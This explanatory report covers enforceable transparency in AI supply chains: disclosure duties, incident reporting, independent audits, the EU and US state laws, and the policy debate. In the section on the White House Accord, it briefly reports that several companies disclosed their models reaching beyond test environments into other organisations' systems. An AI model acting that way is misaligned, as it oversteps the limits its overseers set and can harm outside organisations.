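# Enforceable transparency in AI supply chains: disclosure duties, incident reporting and independent audits

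## What an AI supply chain is and who in it knows what

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components (data, computing power, models, software tools, applications) that produce a deployed AI system. Few firms now build such a system alone. One company trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and be used in many products. Other companies adapt the model, build software around it and sell the result to a bank or a hospital. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some of these organisations to publish information about their models and to report certain accidents to a public authority. Illinois will also make the largest developers hire an outside auditor. The open questions are what each organisation should have to tell its business partners, the regulator and the public, and how anyone could check it.

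The division of labour came about gradually. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to build a predictive model from start to finish. Open datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk then moved much of the data work outside the organisation, and new techniques let developers adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training one from scratch. After 2022, models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it cheap to build on somebody else's model. Hopkins and colleagues regard these changes as normal for a maturing industry.

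In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and call the recipient "downstream". The terms are relative, so a cloud company that also trains models can be both. They started from 36 large model developers, searched the web for public documents about them and used a language model to extract the business relationships. The collection runs to October 2026 and covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. It omits private deals and its coverage is densest around the big model developers, so a small firm that sells software to hospitals could easily be absent.

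### The links, from data to patient

Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the chain with an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation develops a large language model. A healthcare software firm then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) using patient data from two unrelated hospitals. A realistic version adds at least two more participants to these four: a company that builds the transcription model into its patient record software, and a third hospital that buys the software for its wards. Brown (2023) describes a similar arrangement in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. The maker of a tool for finding cancer in lung X-rays buys a voice recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments.

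The chain begins with data and the people who collect and label it. The two hospitals that supply patient records know which patients those records leave out and what their doctors' abbreviations mean, but they know little about what happens after delivery. Similarly, annotators for data firms such as Scale AI and Mercor know how clear the instructions were and how rushed the work was, but may never learn which product it went into.

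Chip companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC supply the computing hardware, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent it out to model developers. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer bought, but usually can't tell what the customer trained with it or on what data. The amount matters legally because California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10²⁶ operations used in training.

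The developer of the base model knows more than anyone about the training data, the tests and the failures found in testing, and it knows which changes are coming. But it does not know the setting in which the model is used. If the transcription firm reaches the model over the internet, the developer may have logs of the requests, but these do not show whether a summary matched what the patient said. If the firm runs its own copy, the developer may not even have the logs.

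At the adaptation stage, the transcription firm knows its fine-tuning data and its own test scores. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the maker of a component usually knows its direct inputs, sometimes knows what went into those, and generally does not know the rest. They call links beyond the maker's knowledge "hidden interactions". Suppose one of the two hospitals that supplied data had also sold its records to a broker, and the model developer had bought them there. The transcription firm would then be testing its tool on records that were already in the base model's training data. The scores would probably make the tool look better than it is, and the firm would have no reason to suspect it.

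The records company, which handles integration, knows which field of the patient's file a summary goes into, how much text that field holds, and whether a doctor has to approve the summary. All it knows about the model is what the transcription firm has told it.

Staff at the hospital that uses the tool (the "deployer", in EU law) know things that nobody upstream does, such as how noisy the ward is and whether a doctor at the end of a night shift rereads the summary. They are also the most likely to notice a mistake. But their contract is with the records company, and they may not know who developed the model. Brown argues that deployers need information from companies further up the chain to meet their own legal responsibilities, and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best fix them. The patient, at the end of the chain, remembers what she told the doctor but may not know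 that software wrote the note.

### Why a fault is hard to trace

Suppose the summaries start dropping negations one Monday, so "do not restart warfarin" is recorded as "restart warfarin". The records company may have changed how it splits long recordings. The transcription firm may have retrained its software on notes from a hospital where doctors write "no" as a symbol that the software strips out. Or the model developer may have updated the base model over the weekend. In that case, the company that caused the error is three firms away from the ward, has no contract with the hospital, and has no sign that anything is wrong.

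Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break a downstream product, and that after some upstream changes the downstream firm cannot restore the old behaviour by adjusting anything on its side. Teams within a single company could resolve this among themselves, but separate companies first have to overcome barriers to communication.

Examining the tool does not reveal the cause either. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a soup, which blend together, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined. More formally, they say that different sets of upstream components can produce the same behaviour at the end of the chain, so the behaviour alone cannot identify the cause. An investigator therefore needs records from the firms that made the components.

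Test results for the base model are a poor guide to the finished tool, because the model's properties do not reliably carry over. In the same work, Hopkins and colleagues also studied base models that satisfy a fairness condition and found that fine-tuning can undo the condition and harm the downstream developer's other goals. A model developer could therefore describe its own model accurately and still leave the transcription firm with the wrong idea about the finished tool.

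Even accurate suppliers can pass on misleading information if each adds a small error. Hopkins and colleagues analysed a case in which a downstream firm must explain its system's outputs. The explanations in question are numerical: they estimate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Computing one can take hundreds or thousands of queries to a model, which is expensive when the model belongs to somebody else, so the firm combines its own explanation with those its suppliers send. Every one of them contains some estimation error. For a straight chain of *d* models, under simplifying assumptions about that error, they proved that

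expected error at the end ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (expected error at the top) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where "error" is the squared distance between the estimated explanation and the exact one, and C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on the size and noisiness of the explanations. If C₃ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Hopkins and colleagues then built artificial chains out of small neural networks and ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each. The longer and wider the chain, the less the combined explanation resembled one computed with access to every model. A rejected job applicant, for example, who followed the combined explanation to reverse the decision would have had to change more about themselves than necessary. Hopkins and colleagues take this as a warning about passing any kind of information along a chain. That extension is plausible, but the proof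 and the experiments concern one family of numerical explanations on toy models, and a written list of known faults might lose much less information as it is passed along.

### Disclosure, incident reporting and audit

Lawmakers have three main instruments for getting information out of the firm that holds it.

- **Disclosure** happens beforehand. The model developer tells the transcription firm that the model sometimes drops negations, or publishes a summary of the training data, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
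- **Incident reporting** happens afterwards. Somebody who learns that the tool has caused harm, or has breached the limits set for it, tells an authority or a supplier within a fixed time.
- **Audit** means that an outsider checks. A body that the company does not control examines non-public material, such as internal test records, against stated criteria.

Disclosure duties, incident reporting and independent audits each cover a weakness in the others. The transcription firm has to trust a disclosure unless somebody audits it, and an auditor who never hears about incidents may spend the year checking the wrong files.

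Whichever instrument a legislature picks, a transparency duty needs five parts to be enforceable: a named duty-holder, a trigger, a recipient, a means of checking and a sanction. Four of these are easy to find in the incident-reporting duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

Any "frontier developer", meaning whoever trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

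The Act is weak on checking whether developers report incidents. Its yearly independent audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor would check whether a developer follows its own published procedure for identifying incidents, which helps, but has no mandate to check that the developer reported each one. To learn of unreported incidents, Illinois relies on whistleblowers, whom the Act protects, and on reports from the public. The duty to report also binds smaller frontier developers, but the fines apply only to "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

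None of this would help the ward, because the duty falls only on the model developer and a wrong drug instruction in one patient's file is far below the Act's threshold.

### The laws and their dates

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the laws and the only one that covers most of the chain. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to the firms that build on them and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from these providers and fine them. Separate, more demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which are AI systems in certain listed uses or in certain regulated products.

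California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of the training data.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 copies much of both laws. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

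| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 1 January 2026 | California: SB 53 and AB 2013 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: enforcement against general-purpose model providers; duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
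| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act. Illinois: SB 315, apart from the framework and audit duties |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: high-risk rules for listed uses |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: framework and audit duties of large frontier developers |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the staggered Illinois dates, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York date. Going by these dates, neither state has received a report under its law as of December 2026.

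The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so older accounts of the Act give dates that are now too early. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates as the regulation.

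The high-risk rules will probably apply to the transcription tool from August 2028, if they apply to it at all. They cover products under several EU laws, including the medical device regulations, so they would cover the tool if it counts as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, and needs a third-party assessment. A vendor may well argue that its tool only saves typing, and the amended Act supports that argument because a system meant purely for convenience or efficiency no longer serves a "safety function". But the definition of a safety component still includes anything whose failure endangers health, and a summary that turns "do not restart warfarin" into its opposite looks like such a failure.

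## Four views on how AI companies should be held to account

The three state laws mostly let developers decide how to make their models safe, as long as they publish certain facts and report certain accidents. Some people think even these requirements are too demanding, and others think they are the wrong ones. Most of the debate is between four positions, and many participants hold parts of more than one.

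### Voluntary commitments and confidential sharing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI), in which the companies promise to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The signatories include one company further up the supply chain, Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips, but none whose main business is adapting or using other firms' models.

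Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The Accord's text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
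2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking its commitments. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress could later turn them into law.

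The Accord has some of the five parts that make a transparency duty enforceable. It has a duty-holder, and the outside auditor provides some means of checking. But the reports go to the company's own board, and there is no sanction. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to tell a regulator or customer about an incident.

Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). When asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

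Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wants the industry to work out which self-imposed rules it can operate within, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management. He expects legislators to learn from the result. On this view, a legislature that acts first will probably set the wrong tests. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because it lacked technical standards, which gives the argument some support.

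Companies also have commercial reasons to behave well. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg likewise spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A bank can buy from a competitor if it fears that a company's AI agent will stray into someone else's network, but it first has to learn that this has happened.

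Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the sharpest case against official rules. He has warned of heavy compliance costs for start-ups and called official guidance on AI "something out of Orwell" because, he says, it treats engineers as too stupid to build AI responsibly without bureaucrats (speech described in IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*). He also sees AI as a race with China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

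The argument for confidentiality is stronger than the argument from good character. A company that investigates its own failure honestly produces a document that plaintiffs could use against it in court. After a hacker took the data of about 100 million people from the American bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to find out how. A federal court in Virginia later ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers who manage such investigations now limit what the investigators write down and who may read it.

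The same could happen with the hospital transcription tool. Suppose an engineer writes a memo in March saying that the model sometimes drops the word "not", and the tool harms a patient in May. The memo would be the best evidence in the patient's lawsuit. Engineers who expect this may report problems by phone instead, and then nobody upstream has a record to learn from. Supporters of confidential sharing would let companies share such findings with each other or the government without creating evidence against themselves.

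The Accord does not provide this protection. An auditor's report to a board committee is a company document, and a court could presumably order the company to produce it. Only a legislature can reliably provide the protection, so anyone who takes the fear of lawsuits seriously needs at least one statute.

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, explains that such a request fails if any senator objects. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security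 incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal law must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether anyone trusted companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history to put safety ahead of their share price.

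One senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so the objection does not show how a majority would vote. Cruz is working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so he does not oppose all legislation. Warner said afterwards that he would keep pushing.

### Legal disclosure duties, with methods left to companies

California came to this position after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire an auditor every year. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended "trust but verify", and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, wrote SB 53 along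 those lines.

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, setting out how it will judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do in that case. The law does not specify which tests to run or how dangerous a model may be. If a developer breaks its own rules or makes a materially false statement about the risk, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

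A developer might, for example, promise to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The law doesn't prescribe that test, but once the promise is in the framework, the developer can't quietly skip it. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable without the legislature needing to understand the science.

Anthropic, which the law regulates, has been among the most explicit defenders of this approach. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. When it endorsed SB 53 later that year, it added that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. This directly answers the Accord, because a company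 that sincerely intends to police itself may still stop when it sees a competitor gain three months by not doing so.

Much of the EU regime for general-purpose models works similarly. The AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply, which leaves companies considerable freedom in how they assess risks. The EU asks for more than California does in two respects. Model providers must give information to firms such as the transcription company. Kahn (2026) also points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that, under the Code, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access for testing.

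High-risk AI systems must pass a "conformity assessment" before sale. Kahn also describes this assessment as external, and reports that some people read the Act as implying independent auditors. Most of the listed uses don't require one. Under Article 43, the provider of a system that scores loan applicants or decides who gets social benefits carries out the assessment itself, so the EU relies largely on the company's own account for those uses too.

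Punishing developers for broken promises encourages them to promise less. A developer that promises twelve specific tests breaks its word if it skips any of them, so it is safer to promise "appropriate" testing, which is a hard promise to break. Defenders can reply that the frameworks are public, so journalists, customers and rivals will notice one that promises little, though this assumes that somebody reads them. They can also reply that legislators can raise the minimum once they have seen what good companies do.

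Critics such as Cruz object instead that if California, New York and Illinois each write their own version, a developer has to satisfy three similar laws with different deadlines. That is an argument for one federal disclosure law, but not necessarily for having none. The Trump administration has also argued for a single standard, but Kahn noted in January 2026 that it had not yet proposed one.

### No trust without outside verification

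Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and as an adviser on how the company should prepare for human-level AI. He left in October 2024 and launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, in January 2026. AVERI aims to persuade the world that outsiders should audit frontier AI companies, and to work out what standards the auditors should use. Brundage described it to Kahn as a "think tank", and it does not intend to carry out audits itself.

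His argument starts from what he saw at OpenAI. The leading companies do test their models, sometimes with outside help, and publish reports. But nobody forces them to run the tests or to report the results to any particular standard. "They kind of write their own rules," he said. Customers and governments therefore have to take the company's word for it. A careless developer can publish a report that readers can't distinguish from a careful developer's.

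Brundage compares this with buying a vacuum cleaner. An independent laboratory has tested the battery against fixed standards to make sure it won't catch fire, so the buyer doesn't need to understand batteries or trust the manufacturer. A hospital that buys a transcription tool has no equivalent, and it is in an even worse position than the vacuum cleaner's owner because the component that might fail came from a company with which it has no contract.

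Brundage thinks audits can begin before a law requires them. Large customers could demand one before they buy. Insurers could refuse to cover a business that depends on an unaudited model, and investors could ask for an audit before putting in a billion dollars. Shareholders may sue a publicly traded developer over the lack of an audit if its shares collapse after an accident. Regulation and international agreements could also require audits. AVERI's founding paper, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 co-authors, proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels", the highest of them strict enough to support a treaty.

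Other industries have often brought in auditors only after a disaster. Brundage hopes that AI will have auditors in place before a crisis, with scrutiny "proportional to the actual impacts and risks of the technology". He admits that few people have the right mix of technical and auditing skills, and that AI companies can usually pay them more. He proposes mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities.

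Supporters of audits often cite finance and aviation, but the two examples support different kinds of oversight. A listed company hires and pays a private firm to audit its accounts, while an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from a public authority before its design can carry passengers. Anyone convinced by the aviation example therefore has a reason to want a regulator as well as private auditors.

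Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that audits companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, thought the Accord's third layer was too loose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough examination, and another with a narrow check by the same firm that designed its controls. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they begin, follow defined criteria, state what they left out and have the quality of their own work reviewed. She also worries that audits only the largest companies can afford would leave out much of the market.

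Eleven days before the Accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already offered a definition. They included Brundage, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), concerns outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, and sets five conditions:

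- The evaluator is independent: the AI company does not own or govern it, gives it no other significant business and makes no payment depend on what it finds.
- The company brings in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, subject only to short-lived redactions for reasons such as security and privacy.
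- The company may not retaliate, and funding continues after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive customer data.

The Accord meets part of the third condition because the external auditor reports to a board committee. It addresses the rest only with the word "independent".

Desai is not the only advocate of audits who would earn money from them. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, has donated to AVERI, and one of its co-founders signed the open letter. The company also writes standards for AI agents and has partnered with the American accountants' institute to offer certification against them. None of this makes Brundage wrong, and buyers of vacuum cleaners benefit from laboratories that charge for their work. But a growing audit industry will have a financial interest in calling for more audits.

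### Transparency as the wrong main target

The remaining critics think all three positions focus on information when the problem is how companies behave. A company can publish everything, report every accident, pass its audit and still release a dangerous product if no rule forbids it.

The best-known philosophical version is Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which challenges the old assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and therefore be able to govern it. A reader may see computer code or test scores without understanding how the system behaves. A company can bury an important fact in thousands of pages, and the system may have changed since the company described it. Even people who understand a fault may have no power to act on it, in which case disclosure may only make them cynical.

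They also object that transparency leaves patients to protect themselves. If the hospital publishes a notice that software writes its clinical notes, a patient is supposed to read the notice, judge the risk and choose another hospital if she objects, but she is ill and there may be no other hospital. A rule that a doctor must approve every change to a medication list would protect her whether or not she had read the notice.

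Ananny and Crawford argue that accountability requires looking across a system, at the people, institutions and technologies it connects, as well as inside the software. Their argument fits AI supply chains rather well. In the example of the dropped negations, even a perfect description of the base model would not reveal that the hospital's night staff had stopped rereading the summaries.

Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, argue that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance and so help excuse the practices it should have exposed. The term "audit-washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which a company advertises environmental virtues it lacks. A developer with such an audit would be harder to challenge than one with no audit, because it could show the certificate to a regulator or a court. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*,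 raises a similar doubt about whether Anthropic's arrangements for independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

People who hold this view propose three main substitutes, often in combination. *Limits on conduct* forbid certain acts or require certain precautions, as the EU does with its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes. *Liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harms that legislators didn't foresee. *Licensing* requires a company to get an authority's approval before it releases a model.

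All three have supporters in Congress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Roll Call reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has called for mandatory testing before release and plans a bill on the liability of AI firms. Warner's bill combines incident reports and access to models with binding technical standards.

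But the argument that transparency fits the problem badly also applies to the alternatives. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found two recurring faults. A tool may not match the harm it is supposed to prevent, and its goals may conflict with other things people want, such as competition or privacy. A licensing scheme, for instance, needs officials who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and it may protect established companies from newcomers. Guha and colleagues recommend asking what exact harm each proposal addresses and whether an agency could run it.

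Liability and limits on conduct also depend on information. The patient who received the wrong drug has to show which company's change caused the error, and her lawyer needs the engineer's memo to prove it. A regulator that forbids a practice has to find out who is doing it. So the more moderate critics, who want transparency to support other rules, not replace them, have the better case. But they disagree with the defenders of confidential sharing, who want to keep that memo out of court. A law can keep the report out of court and still let the plaintiff obtain the underlying facts, but the outcome of some cases will depend on where it draws the line between the two.

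### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement concerns facts. Five questions matter most.

- **Does information travel along the chain?** If model developers already warn the firms that build on their models, because customers insist on it, a legal duty adds little. If warnings stop at the first contract, the hospital needs a law, or a supplier that is liable whether or not it gave a warning.
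- **Does anybody use what companies publish?** California's approach assumes an audience that notices a thin safety framework or a broken promise. Ananny and Crawford doubt that such an audience exists, or that it could do much.
- **Does incident reporting teach anyone anything?** Reports might prevent the next accident, or they might fill a database that nobody analyses. It also matters whether people report more honestly when the reports stay confidential.
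- **Can auditors be independent and see enough?** Brundage's case needs both. An auditor with full access who fears losing the client is of limited use, and so is a fearless one who sees only what the company selects.
- **Do sanctions bite?** A fine of $1 million may mean little to a company with billions in revenue, though a public lawsuit or a lost customer may mean more. If reputation alone keeps companies honest, the Accord's lack of penalties matters less than its critics believe.

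## What firms in the chain need to tell one another

Nobody seems to have counted how many warnings pass from one firm to the next, so the evidence on whether firms already tell each other what matters is indirect. It covers how much of the chain a company can see, what happens to information as it moves between firms, and what contracts and laws require. It suggests that direct customers usually learn something about a model, but that their own customers often learn nothing.

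### What each side needs to know

In the hospital example, the transcription firm needs the developer's test results for the base model and an account of how the developer got them, because "97% accurate" means little if every test recording came from a quiet room. It also needs to know which faults the developer has found, such as dropped negations, and which uses the developer permits. Before the developer changes or withdraws a version, the firm needs enough notice to rerun its own tests. The records company needs the same things from the transcription firm, and the hospital needs them from the records company.

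Firms also have to pass information up the chain to the model developer, which can't fix a fault it hasn't heard about. The developer needs to know what people use the model for, how it fails and how other firms have modified it. Suppose the tool drops a "not" about once a month in each of forty hospitals. Each hospital will probably treat the error as a one-off, and only a supplier to all forty could notice the pattern.

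In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) separates information that a supplier should send unasked ("push") from information that a customer should request ("pull"). A customer can't ask about an update it doesn't know is coming, so suppliers should push notices of version changes, new faults and patches. Pull suits questions that only the customer would think of, such as whether anyone tested the model on Portuguese drug names. Schnurr also suggests that suppliers pass on serious incidents from other products that use the same component. The forty hospitals could then learn about each other's errors.

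### How far each company can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can see of its own supply chain its "accountability horizon". This limit is often close, and a company may understand little about firms even one or two steps away. They treat accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a body that can impose consequences, such as a regulator. A records company can't explain why a summary lost a word if the cause lies beyond its horizon.

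Suppliers have the same problem when they look down the chain. According to Cobbe and colleagues, companies that sell AI over the internet typically do little to check who their customers are or what they intend, and give at least their smaller customers a standard contract. A customer may then resell the service under another name. For example, some exam-monitoring software sold to universities repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A supplier in Amazon's position knows the software company but not necessarily the universities, let alone the students.

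System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types, show how little of the chain a firm can sometimes see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own, and that each sees only the ones it wrote. Suppose the transcription firm tells the model to leave out anything uncertain, and the records company tells it to stay under 400 characters. Both instructions are sensible, but together they might lead the model to drop a "not" from the summary, and neither firm could find out why by reading its own prompt.

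*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers. It adds that a risk may also go unreported because the supplier does not realise it has created one, or because the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. A duty to disclose known faults would help when suppliers keep them confidential. It would not help in the other two cases, where nobody knows of the fault yet and somebody has to test the finished combination to find it.

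The mapping study by Cen and colleagues gives an idea of how many companies in the chain a firm may be unable to see. They searched month by month from November 2022 and used a language model to read every document twice. After they removed rarely mentioned organisations and unclear relationships, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They tried to check 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every respect they checked, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

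OpenAI has at most 311 direct partners in the goods-and-services part of this network, but 852 organisations lie within two steps downstream of it. At least 541 of them are therefore customers of OpenAI's customers. For instance, the dataset records that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. In such an arrangement, a warning from the developer has to pass through the cloud company unless the developer publishes it.

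The network is also very concentrated. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% hold about 80% of the relationships. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have an equal share of the relationships and 1 when one company has them all, is 0.835. It is higher for computing hardware (0.881) and models (0.873), and lowest for data (0.764).

This concentration is probably due partly to the method, since Cen and colleagues started their search from large model developers. They also counted relationships rather than money, and about 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. But the basic picture is plausible, and it implies that a duty on a few dozen developers could reach much of the industry. It also implies that one developer that keeps quiet about a fault can leave hundreds of firms exposed.

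Companies in the chain also rely on a great deal of shared software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects that firms use to build AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages. More worryingly, they found that AI systems degrade silently when something upstream changes. An ordinary program often crashes after an incompatible update, which leads someone to investigate, but a transcription tool keeps producing fluent summaries, so notice of the change may be the only warning anyone gets.

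### What gets lost along the way

Information that does get past the first customer may be less accurate when it arrives, as the numerical explanations were in experiments by Hopkins and colleagues. Their example was a hiring tool built on other companies' software for reading CVs, and each simulated candidate had 12 numerical features. They computed the explanations with LIME, which queried a model 50 or 100 times with slightly changed inputs and fitted a simple formula to the answers. An explanation pieced together from the suppliers' separate explanations suggested different changes to a rejected candidate than one from a single company with full access.

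The size of the loss depends on whether each handover amplifies or shrinks earlier errors. In the bound that Hopkins and colleagues proved, an amplification constant of 2 would multiply the error at the top of a five-model chain by 2⁴, or 16, before adding the errors made on the way down. With a constant of 0.5, the original error would shrink to a sixteenth of its size. They conclude that a legislature that requires explanations must either keep chains short or demand more accuracy from upstream firms as chains grow.

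It would also help if each firm forwarded its suppliers' written warnings unchanged and added its own page, instead of writing a new summary. The hospital would then read the developer's own sentence about negations rather than the records company's summary of the transcription firm's summary.

### What model developers must tell their customers

The three US state laws require firms to disclose information to the public and the state, while the EU AI Act also sets duties between firms. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep one set of documentation for the authorities and another for firms that build the model into their own systems. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

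Annex XI of the Act lists what belongs in the file that the AI Office and national regulators can request. Annex XII lists what downstream firms get. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, combines the two lists in a "Model Documentation Form" that marks who receives each item. The main items divide as follows.

| Item | AI Office, on request | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|
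| Release date, licence, acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output formats, maximum sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) | Exact | A range |
| Type and origin of training data, how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, how the developer selected it, checks for bias | Yes | No |
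| Design choices in training and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |

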